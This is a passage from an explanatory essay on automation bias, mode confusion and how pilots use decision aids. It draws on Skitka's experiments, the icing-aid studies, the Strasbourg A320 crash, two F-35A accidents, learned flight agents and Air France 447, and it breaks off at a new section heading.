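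That sum weights every event equally. If one of the twelve had been a real engine fire, five extra correct button presses elsewhere would not have made up for getting it wrong.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that students overrated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. They obeyed most of its wrong instructions even though they believed it was wrong more often than it was. The aid also did not seem to save them much effort, since they rated the task as equally hard with or without it and their joystick tracking was no better with it.

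Responsibility is a somewhat better predictor of errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Those who believed that it made them more accurate also made more errors. But students answered these questions and estimated the aid's reliability after the session, so their answers may reflect what had happened in it. In the table of correlations, students who estimated that the aid failed more often made fewer errors, although Skitka describes the opposite pattern and finds it contradictory. The pattern in the table would be expected even if trust had no influence, because students who catch the aid's failures know about more of them.

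### Partners, prompts and accountability

An airliner has two pilots, and the second should help catch errors. Skitka tested this with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In training, some students learned that they could check the instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

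On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and having a partner, being prompted and being trained made no significant difference. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small benefit from having a partner, but a large one should have shown up. If one person misses about 31% of events and a second person watches independently and equally well, both will miss the same event about 9.5% of the time, so pairs would miss about 0.57 of six events. The partners weren't providing such an independent check. They may have been loafing, distracted by the sums, or both reassured by the aid's silence.

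Crews also obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average. Here the training did matter. Students who had heard about the two errors obeyed 2.59 (43%), compared with 3.31 for those whom the experimenters told to verify every instruction and 3.84 for those with the usual training. Working alone or in a pair again made no significant difference, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. The prompt may have failed because it appeared with every instruction, so it didn't help students tell which ones were wrong.

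Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study found both kinds of error in two-person crews of professional pilots. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows that a second pilot doesn't eliminate the errors, but it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces them.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the 1998 study, the experimenters held some pilots accountable for their performance, with no significant effect. However, pilots who reported *feeling* accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, as Mosier also notes. This may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a later experiment from the same research programme, published in 2000, students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their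 decisions. The results may differ because airline pilots already expect to answer for what they do, so an experimenter's reminder adds little.

### Ignoring the gauges or never looking at them

A person who commits a commission error may have looked at the contrary evidence and rejected it, or may have failed to look. Skitka tried to find out which by giving people the evidence directly. Seventy students read a story, similar to the scenario in the checklist study, about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

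A score of +1 meant that a student always followed the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so on average students gave the computer no special authority. They generally sided with whichever source was more reliable, regardless of how far away the airport was. But the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so many individuals did favor one source over the other.

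Two more scenarios tested another explanation, that people in the earlier experiments had favoured action over inaction. In those experiments, the aid had nearly always recommended doing something while the gauges implied doing nothing. Skitka had 69 students imagine a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and 61 imagine a similar conflict at a nuclear power plant. For some students the computer called for a shutdown, and for others the gauges did. Students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to follow whichever source called for action. At the nuclear plant, the average score was +0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was strongest when failing to act might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, it appeared when stopping was safe but not when stopping meant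 pulling over in a dangerous neighbourhood.

Skitka concludes that commission errors mostly come from people acting before they have looked at the other evidence, and that both kinds of error are fundamentally failures of vigilance. The scenarios support this only partly, because they gave students exact reliability figures and unlimited time, nearly the opposite of the conditions in a cockpit emergency. Later experiments with simulated process control have found that commission errors can have several causes. Some people don't finish cross-checking. Others see the contradictory reading and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Making the evidence easier to find would help with incomplete checking, but it might do little for people who have already looked at it.

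The preference for action is a separate worry because a false alarm that recommends doing nothing is probably less dangerous than one that recommends shutting down an engine or firing a missile, even if the two alarms are equally reliable.

### When is obeying the machine a reasonable bet?

If an alert is usually right, following it may be the best choice on the information available, even when the alert turns out to be wrong. Calling that commission error a "bias" implies that the person should have done something else.

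Suppose an engine fire alert goes off, and let *q* be the probability that it is genuine. Let *M* be the cost of failing to act on a real fire, and *F* the cost of shutting down a healthy engine. Ignoring the alert costs *qM* on average, and obeying it costs (1 − *q*)*F*. Obeying is therefore better than ignoring when

*q* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If an untreated engine fire is 20 times as bad as a needless shutdown, obeying a fire alert is better than ignoring it whenever the chance of a real fire is above 1/21, or about 5%. A pilot choosing between the two should therefore obey even an alert that is usually false, if the chance of a fire is above 5%.

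Pilots usually have another option, which is to check first. If a check costs *c* in time and attention and reliably separates real fires from false ones, it is better than simply obeying when

*c* < (1 − *q*)*F*

The relevant comparison for automation bias is between the effort of checking an alert and the expected harm from acting on it unchecked. Checking isn't worth the trouble when false alerts are very rare or wrong actions do little harm, but skipping a quick check is hard to defend when false alerts are common and a wrong action does serious harm.

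The value of *q* can be much lower than a system's good record suggests. Over a million flights, a fire detector might catch all ten engine fires and raise 50 false alarms. It would behave correctly on 99.995% of flights, but only 10 of its 60 alerts would be genuine, so *q* would be about 17%. Obeying an alert is still better than ignoring it, but a pilot who can check the engine temperature before shutting anything down should do so.

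By this standard, the behaviour of Skitka's students is not clearly irrational. The aid gave them 94 instructions, six of which were wrong. To catch those six, they would have had to check all 94 while continuously tracking a moving target. The experiment did not measure tracking errors and missed events on a common scale, so nobody can calculate whether the checks would have been worthwhile. Moray's objection to the complacency research applies here too.

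The pilots in the fire study have a weaker defence. Their check took a few seconds, and they could have throttled the engine back in the meantime, which they favoured in their questionnaire answers. They might reply that in their experience a fire message always means a fire, so *q* was close to 1 and shutting down was a fair bet. The phantom memories count against that reply, because a pilot who had knowingly relied on the message alone would presumably remember having no other evidence. Calling many of these pilots biased therefore seems justified, but the evidence comes from what they said about the decision rather than from the shutdown itself.

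Checking is also harder when time is short. Mosier reports a later study in which pilots checked more when their instruments conflicted, but searched less thoroughly and diagnosed less accurately when they had to hurry.

### The icing study

The clearest numbers on how much wrong advice harms pilots' performance come from research on icing. Ice can cause a stall, in which the airflow separates from a wing or from the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) and the surface stops producing the force it should. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. In a tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself and the pilot has to pull it up. Because these remedies are nearly opposite, a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the stall worse.

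Pilots are badly placed to judge icing. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots and found that 93% of the 386 who replied detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. The project proposed a system to infer the effects of ice from changes in how the aircraft flies and pass the results to the crew.

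Sarter and Schroeder tested two cockpit aids for dealing with ice with 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that ice can cause, so pilots had some evidence of their own. The aids were right 70% of the time.

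Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30.00% of the time without an aid, 18.08% of the time when an aid gave them correct information, and 88.89% of the time when it gave them incorrect information.

If the aid is right with probability *r*, the expected stall rate is

18.08*r* + 88.89(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.70 this comes to about 39%, so the aid as tested would cause more stalls than it prevented. Setting the expression equal to 30.00 gives the break-even point:

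*r* = (88.89 − 30.00)/(88.89 − 18.08) = 58.89/70.81 ≈ 0.83

The aid reduces stalls only if it is right more than about 83% of the time. Correct information lowers the stall rate by about 12 percentage points and incorrect information raises it by about 59, so one wrong answer cancels the benefit of about five right ones. The student experiment gave a similar ratio of four to one, but the tasks were so different that the agreement may well be a coincidence.

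The 83% break-even point depends heavily on how well pilots do alone. If unaided pilots stalled 20% of the time and nothing else changed, the aid would need to be right 97% of the time. If they stalled 40% of the time, 69% would be enough. With only nine unaided pilots, an error of that size in the baseline is quite possible. The calculation also assumes that pilots would respond to a better aid as they did to this one. The research on complacency suggests they might check a better aid less and so do even worse when it failed. Even if every wrong answer led to a stall, though, the break-even point would rise only to about 85%.

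The 83% figure counts only stalls, in a task where the wrong action is nearly the opposite of the right one, so it is not a general standard for advice to pilots. The method can be applied to other tasks, but each task requires performance rates without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice. Many evaluations of decision aids leave out the rate with wrong advice.

### Status displays, command displays and confidence

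In the icing study, wrong information did more harm when it came as a command, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Commands were probably worse because they let the pilot skip the reasoning that a status display requires. To get from "ice on the tailplane" to pulling the nose up, a pilot has to think about what the aircraft is doing, and may notice that the shaking doesn't fit. Rovira and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a simulated battlefield task.

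A command display is also meant to save that step, so Bragg and colleagues suggest choosing the display according to the situation. A command display may be better when the pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have severe consequences. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because it doesn't settle which display to use when a decision is urgent and a mistake would be severe, such as whether to act on a cue to fire a missile like the ones Centaur gave in the Gripen.

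The advantage of status displays is also less certain than it first appeared. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to the icing task with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches, and did not find the difference between status and command displays again. This wasn't an exact replication, since the earlier pilots were not instructors and half of the later ones had extra information about the aid. But the original study compared two groups of only nine, so its result needed to be replicated. There is much better evidence that wrong advice harms pilots than that status displays protect them from it.

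McGuirl and Sarter mainly tested whether pilots would use the aid better if they knew when to doubt it. Fifteen pilots knew only its overall reliability. The other fifteen also saw a continually updated estimate of the system's confidence in its own performance. The second group had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy more precisely, and more often reversed their first response when that response wasn't working.

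The break-even calculation suggests why this could help. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of cases and 45% of the time in the other half, for an average of 70%. At the rates from the earlier study, a pilot who knows only the average and always follows the aid will stall about 39% of the time. A pilot who can tell the cases apart, follows the same aid only in the half where it is more reliable and flies unaided in the rest will stall about 26% of the time, compared with 30% for always flying without it.

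Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, also argue that people using AI advice need to readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or when it conflicts with other sources. But confidence displays haven't improved decisions in every task researchers have tried, and they depend on the system's confidence estimates being accurate. If the aid in the example reported 95% confidence in every case, the pilot would follow it every time and be back at 39%.

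## Mode confusion and automation surprises

An autopilot has many functions, unlike the aid in the icing study, which had only one that its pilots always knew. Pilots can get into trouble even when every part of the autopilot works and every instruction they give is sensible, because its current mode can make an instruction do something they did not intend.

Caps lock is an everyday example of a mode. The same key types "a" or "A" depending on a state that the typist set earlier and may have forgotten. Caps lock changes only when someone presses a key, but Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that an airliner's automation can also change modes without any action by the pilot. On a Boeing 737-300, a pilot who asks for a climb at a fixed rate puts the autopilot in vertical speed mode. If the rate is too steep for the aircraft to maintain its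 speed, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that protects the speed and lets the rate of climb change. If this leaves the pilot in an unexpected mode, the error is a failure to step in rather than a wrong action.

Some transitions fall between these cases because the pilot changes the mode as a side effect of doing something else. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. It was in "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle and height limits in the programmed route don't apply. A pilot could select this mode deliberately by pulling the altitude knob, but dialling in a lower altitude also selected it if the autopilot was already levelling off, which it began to do within 200 feet of the previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot dialled in a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within that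 range. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to build up enough thrust.

### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, lists 90 passengers and six crew on board. Nine people survived.

The pilots had set the descent on a panel where one small window served two modes. The number in the window was an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate of descent in vertical speed mode. A single button switched between the modes, and much of the later controversy was about that button, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The crew's recorded conversation suggests that they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*. In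 vertical speed mode, the digits "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, so the two displays differed by a decimal point and the mode label.

The difference in the aircraft's path was much larger. For a given ground speed in knots,

descent rate in feet per minute ≈ 101.3 × speed × tan(angle)

At 137 knots, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees produces a descent rate of 800 feet per minute, while a rate of 3,300 feet per minute requires an angle of about 13 degrees.

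The official findings in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report of the Commission of Investigation into the Accident* (1993) confirm these numbers. The FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022) gives the findings in English. The descent settled at 3,300 feet per minute, while the published approach called for about 800. It began 11 nautical miles from the Strasbourg radio beacon and ended 8.2 miles from it, at a height of 2,620 feet, so the crew had roughly a minute to notice.

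Many accounts treat the mode error as a fact. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, for example, states that the crew did not notice which mode the panel was in. The commission more cautiously found that the aircraft was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode, but it could not rule out a faulty button or a target value corrupted between the panel and the autopilot. It had found no sign of a fault in this aircraft's panel, but several months after the accident there were reports of anomalies in the panels of other A320s. The commission calls confusion between the two modes "probable" in another chapter of its report, translated in the FAA's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022).

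That verdict seems fair, but it covers only how the descent began. The commission added that in all the other scenarios, the crew must have missed a very abnormal flight path. Even if a button had been broken, that would not explain why the crew failed to notice the descent during that minute. They had just changed their plan to avoid a delay, and the aircraft was still to the left of its approach track. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, so no alarm would have warned them as they approached the mountain. Airbus later changed the display to show descent rates with four digits, which makes them much harder to mistake for angles.

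### What surprised 737 pilots

One accident can show that a design makes an error more likely, but not how often pilots are confused. Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots about this in the 1980s. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 737-300 pilots, with similar results, and also asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies, a response rate of 15%. Pilots who had an incident to describe were probably more likely to reply, so the incident descriptions are more useful than the survey's percentages, which are weak evidence about pilots in general.

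In one of them, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller held them at 29,000. They levelled off there but did not update the cruise altitude in the flight management system. At the point where the descent should have begun, the automation was on but the aircraft stayed level. While the crew worked out why, its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which took it to its maximum speed and set off an alert at air traffic control.

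The pilots sent in 38 reports about how the system calculates such descents and 28 about mode changes they had not commanded. Another 54 were about slight differences between the airline's three versions of the software. An entry that one version accepted could fail in another, which displayed only the message "Invalid Entry." Pilots often had this problem when they were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to their flying at the wrong altitude.

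Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly. By the last sessions they could operate the system, but many could not explain why their inputs had worked, and they struggled when a situation did not match a procedure.

The two researchers then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the reported difficulties. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor as co-pilot. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it.

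Fewer than six of the twenty pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The results were much worse when Sarter and Woods asked how the pilots would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off power, so the pilot must disconnect it before pulling the throttles back, or they will advance again. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and one of the four who included it did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

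They also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft was following the runway's guidance beams, which a pilot might have to do immediately to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three methods that worked, seven knew none, and fourteen suggested at least one that would have failed.

Later in the approach, the experimenters cut off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Only 54% could then explain what the failure meant for the aircraft. No whole number of the twenty pilots gives that percentage, but seven out of thirteen does, so some pilots were probably never asked.

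These results mostly measure knowledge rather than flying. The take-off and approach-mode problems only required pilots to answer questions. Two who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle said they would have held the throttles back by hand. That might work, though Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who didn't expect the throttles to move would think of it in time. But these pilots also had an instructor beside them who had told them not to hurry, so the experiment was in some ways easier than a real emergency.

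It also exposed gaps that the pilots hadn't known about. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If that is common, questionnaires will understate the problem.

In the later 1990s the same researchers studied the A320, whose automation is more autonomous than the 737-300's. They collected pilots' reports of surprises and ran a simulation of complete flights. Mode errors still occurred, but there seemed to be a greater risk that pilots would step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought the A320's greater autonomy might be the reason, which is plausible, but the two aircraft also differed in many other ways.

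### Why pilots lose track

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces automation surprises to a gap between what the crew think the automation is set to do and what it will do. The crew usually discover the gap later, from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies past the point of descent, and seldom from the displays. The consequences depend on how much time is left. At 29,000 feet, the crew in the survey had time to recover with a fast and embarrassing descent, but the crew near Strasbourg had only about a minute to notice the gap and respond.

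Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its displays give weak feedback, and the pilots have a wrong or incomplete mental model of how it works. Feedback can be weak even when the information is available. The cruise altitude that kept the aircraft level at 29,000 feet was available the whole time, on a page of the flight computer that nobody had open. A pilot may have to combine the mode display, the values on the control panel and several such pages to know what the aircraft will do next.

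Weak feedback also keeps pilots from correcting faulty mental models. A pilot who misunderstands a mode can learn from its behaviour only if that behaviour is visible and a situation arises that exposes the mistake. Most flights never test the misunderstanding, and pilots can avoid modes they find confusing. This would explain how pilots with 1,000 hours on an aircraft can misunderstand its throttles.

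Wiener called automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds work in busy ones. In cruise, the flight management system does most of the navigation and the pilots have little else to do. If a controller changes the runway near the airport, one pilot has to look down and type while the aircraft descends. Woods and Sarter's general explanation is that people need to exchange more information with the machine when a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, so any awkwardness in doing so causes the most trouble when they have the least time.

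The experienced pilots in the simulator had learned to switch to simpler automation when they were busy. For a navigation task at low altitude, 93% of them used the simple control panel, whereas 83% of the pilots in training programmed the computer. For a descent from 29,000 feet, where there was time to type, 79% of the experienced pilots used the computer. But each switch to simpler automation is another mode change to keep track of. One of the most common slips in the simulator was to enter a new target and then forget to engage the mode that would act on it. Five of the six pilots in training did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots.

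### When a display tells too little

Deciding when feedback is too weak is a matter of judgment. Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and the engineer Michael Heymann worked out a formal way to answer one part of the question, whether a display gives a pilot enough information to predict the next mode.

Let *s* be the complete state of the machine, including stored values that the pilot can't see. Let *d*(*s*) be what the display shows in that state. An event *e* might be a button press or the aircraft's arrival at some point, and *m*(*s*, *e*) is the mode that follows. The display is sufficient only if, for every pair of states and every event,

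*d*(*s*₁) = *d*(*s*₂) implies *m*(*s*₁, *e*) = *m*(*s*₂, *e*)

If two states look the same on the display, the same event must lead to the same mode. If it can lead to different modes, no pilot, however skilled or attentive, can predict the next mode from the display alone.

Two 737s could be cruising at 29,000 feet with the same modes engaged and identical main displays, but with different cruise altitudes stored. If one has 29,000 feet stored and the other still has 31,000, the first will start down at the point of descent while the second stays level. Pilots therefore cannot tell from the main display alone whether their aircraft will descend.

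This counterexample disappears if the page with the stored altitude counts as part of the display. Similarly, someone who read only the digits on the A320's panel and overlooked the decimal point could not have known what the aircraft would do, but the panel also carried a label for the mode. A designer who counts everything in the cockpit as part of the display will pass almost any system. A fairer test counts only what a pilot can be expected to look at in the time available, which the mathematics can't determine.

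Degani and Heymann also compare the machine with the pilot's mental model, running both through the same sequence of events and looking for points where the machine is in one mode and the model predicts another. The abandoned take-off is an error of this kind. The mode display has different labels below and above 64 knots, so it distinguishes the state in which the throttles will advance again from the one in which they will stay where they are. But only five of the twenty pilots expected to see both labels during the take-off roll. A new display wouldn't help much there, but training might. The method can't detect a pilot who has a good display and a correct model but doesn't look at the display. It also requires a complete list of the machine's states and transitions, which the makers of an autopilot have, at least in principle.

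### How common surprises are, and whether callouts help

In De Boer and Dekker's field survey, about 200 Dutch airline pilots reported around three automation surprises a year each, few of which had serious consequences. A survey can count only the confusions that pilots discovered, so it would miss a crew who misunderstood a mode throughout a flight but were never affected by the mistake.

The survey also compared two explanations. In one, a surprise happens because an individual failed to monitor the automation well enough, perhaps out of complacency. In the other, the "sensemaking" account, pilots act on an interpretation of the flight that they keep building with their colleagues and instruments, and are surprised when the aircraft does something that doesn't fit it. The pilots' answers fitted the sensemaking account well, as Dekker, a long-standing critic of the idea of complacency,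 would have expected. Although pilots may find it easier to recall a confusing situation than their own inattention, the result agrees with the simulator study, where pilots looked straight at a display and missed what had changed.

In 1996 an FAA review team that included Woods and Sarter found weaknesses in how crews in modern cockpits managed automation and kept track of its modes. The team traced these weaknesses to design, training and regulation, not just to careless pilots. Seventeen years later, in 2013, a working group of regulators, manufacturers and airlines reported to the FAA that mode confusion was still a common weakness.

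Airlines had tried callouts, in which a pilot reads each mode change aloud from the display so that both pilots know about it. The 2013 report found that this often failed. The earlier research suggests several reasons. A pilot can't call out a change without noticing it first, and unnoticed changes are the ones that cause trouble. Changes also come in bursts during the approach, when both pilots are busy and one may be talking to a controller. A pilot can also read a label without understanding what it means for the flight. Some pilots in the simulator study could describe the autothrottle's modes correctly but did not use that knowledge when they had to plan an abandoned take-off. A callout at every change may also become a habit, much as the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students when it came with every instruction. Pilots would probably do better to say which mode they expect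 before they press the button, because a wrong prediction exposes a faulty mental model while there is still time to correct it.

Other remedies also have drawbacks. Sarter and Woods suggest having fewer modes, signalling changes by sound or touch, and displaying a history of what the automation has done. They also consider requiring everyone's consent before the system acts on any input. That would prevent many surprises, but it would return to the crew much of the work the automation was meant to remove.

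### Two F-35A accidents

Fighters have modes even without AI on board. In each of two recent accidents, an F-35A, a single-seat American fighter, was in a state that didn't suit what it was doing. The pilot played a very different part in each.

On 19 May 2020 an instructor pilot flew an F-35 back to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida at night after a training flight. The jet's speed hold, which automatically keeps a chosen airspeed, was on and set to 202 knots. According to Air Force Times' *Eglin F-35 crash resulted from tired, distracted pilot and unresponsive tail glitch* (2020), this was normal at that point in the approach, but the pilot should have switched the hold off before landing so that the jet could slow down. The pilot was distracted by other problems and left it on. The jet touched down about 50 knots too fast and at too shallow an angle, then bounced.

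The Air Force's investigation board named the speed setting as the main cause, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. This part of the accident resembles an airline mode error, because the setting was right when the pilot made it and became wrong later in the flight. It was mode confusion in the strict sense only if the pilot had a false belief about the mode, such as thinking the speed hold was off. A pilot distracted by a faulty helmet display may not be thinking about the mode at all. The published findings fit a pilot who forgot the mode better than one who was mistaken about it. The remedy is probably similar in either case, such as a conspicuous warning if the speed hold is still on when the wheels are down.

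The board's other main cause was the aircraft's flight control logic. After the bounce, it moved the tail surfaces against control inputs that appeared to be the right ones for a recovery. The board also listed ineffective simulator training as a contributing factor. The Eglin accident began with the pilot's lapse, and the flight control logic then made recovery harder.

The 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* is the official summary of an F-35 accident at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid and frozen, so the nose wheel did not retract properly. The pilot ran through several checklists and held a conference call with engineers, then tried to straighten the wheel. During those attempts, ice formed inside the struts of the main landing gear and stopped them from extending fully.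 A strut that isn't fully extended normally means that the aircraft's weight is resting on it, so all the valid sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground, and its flight controls switched to the rules for ground operation. The jet was still in the air and became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

Nothing in that account suggests pilot mode confusion. The aircraft changed mode by itself because its software had registered the wrong state, much as a Turkish Airlines 737 did in 2009 when a faulty height reading put its autothrottle into landing mode. Extra sensors didn't help, because ice affected them all in the same way. A display of the system's confidence, like the one that helped pilots in the later icing study, might have made matters worse, because matching readings look like strong evidence. A clearer mode display could at best have shown the pilot why the jet had stopped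 responding. It would be safer for the software to compare the wheel sensors' readings with something the ice can't affect, such as airspeed and height, before it changes mode.

### Modes and learned agents

The analysis so far applies to systems whose modes were defined by engineers. An autopilot has a list of modes, and a pilot can check the mode display to see what it is doing. An agent that learned to fly by practising in simulation has no such list, because its behaviour comes from the weights of a neural network and no engineer decided where one kind of manoeuvre should end and another begin.

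Automation can surprise a crew even when it has no list of modes. When the agent flying the X-62A needed to turn left and instead banked right and pushed, its crew had the same questions as the 737 pilots, but no mode label would have answered them. The crew had a faulty mental model of an agent that even its developers could describe only roughly. This was not mode confusion in the strict sense, because the agent had no modes.

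Pilots will probably invent modes for a learned agent even if it has none. After enough flights they may say that it has "gone defensive" or is "setting up a shot", and these names may predict its behaviour well most of the time. The danger is when the agent switches from one behaviour to another. An autopilot changes mode at a definite point that pilots can learn, such as 200 feet from a target altitude. A learned agent may switch because of a small difference in the opponent's speed, and the speed at which it switches may depend on a dozen other readings.

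Engineers can still run a version of Degani and Heymann's test without the list. They can collect pairs of simulated situations that look the same on the pilot's display and check whether the agent acts differently in them. One pair in which it does is enough to prove that the display is insufficient for predicting the agent, but testing pairs can't prove that the display is sufficient, because there are far too many situations to test. If the agent has a memory, its behaviour can also depend on earlier events, so the engineers have to compare whole histories.

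By contrast, engineers define the agent's authority in ordinary software around the network. That software sets whether the agent may only advise, may also manoeuvre the aircraft, or may cue a shot. These levels of authority are modes in the same sense as those of an A320, with definite transitions that a display can show and an engineer can check.

An agent that both flies the aircraft and cues the pilot to fire could recreate the problem of the A320's window, where one indication had two meanings. Suppose the agent lights a cue to fire, calculated for the turn it expects to continue. The pilot then takes the controls to avoid something, and the cue stays lit. The cue is now wrong if it is still based on the agent's turn, but it may be right if the software has recalculated it for the pilot's flying, and the light looks the same in both cases. A Gripen pilot who took back control from Centaur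 would have needed to know what happened to its fire commands. A designer can remove the ambiguity by cancelling every cue when control changes hands, but the pilot would then lose some good shots.

The choice of agent is also a mode. In the Have Remy flights, it determined how the jet would respond to a missile. Each retrained version of an agent adds another mode, possibly under the same name. Three versions of one airline's software led to 54 complaints from 135 pilots, even though the versions differed only slightly and a technical bulletin could have listed the differences. The developers of a retrained agent may not be able to list everything that has changed, because they may not know all of it.

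## What Air France 447 and other airline accidents show

An airliner's flight controls can also switch to different rules in flight, as the F-35's did at Eielson. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the switch came within seconds of the crew losing the autopilot and airspeed readings. The aircraft hit the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. Search teams took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. The recorders held about 1,300 kinds of measurement and the cockpit conversation, which can be used to check which of the errors described so far occurred at each stage.

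### Four minutes over the Atlantic

At about 2:00 (BEA, *Final Report*, 2012), the captain left the cockpit for a rest, and two co-pilots took over in cloud and darkness at 35,000 feet. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. The captain had implied that the less experienced pilot was in charge, but never said so to both of them together.

Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes briefly. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, the computers detected that their readings disagreed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an alarm. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later.

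The flight-control computers also switched from one set of rules, "normal law", to another, "alternate law". Under normal law, they limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so that the pilot cannot stall the aircraft. Alternate law lacked this protection, so the crew had only a spoken warning, a chirping sound and the shaking of the airframe to alert them that a stall was near.

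The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The pilot flying said he had the controls, made large side-to-side corrections and pulled back on the stick. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up, and the climb rate reached 7,000 feet per minute. The stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. At 2:10:16 the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds and began reading out system messages.

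The engines were producing less thrust than level flight required, so the aircraft could climb this fast only by giving up speed. Even if thrust had exactly balanced drag, an aircraft that starts at speed *v*₁ and climbs a height *h* would end up at

*v*₂ = √(*v*₁² − 2*gh*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The A330 was moving through the air at about 470 knots. (The displayed figure was lower because the instruments register pressure, and the air is thin at that height.) A climb of 3,000 feet would reduce 470 knots to about 391. Lift at a given angle of attack varies with the square of the speed, so the wing would lose about 30% of its lift and would have to meet the air at a steeper angle to hold the aircraft up.

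The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. By 2:10:47 the nose had come down to about 6 degrees above the horizon, and the left-hand speed display was working again. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose, then reappeared and indicated a climb.

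The stall warning began again at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and pulled back. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, it was descending at 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up.

A few seconds later the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and could not trigger the warning without them. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28.

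This reversal probably came too late to decide the outcome. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew who understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. The crew lost the aircraft mainly in the first minute, when the warning was working more or less as designed.

### Which errors fit

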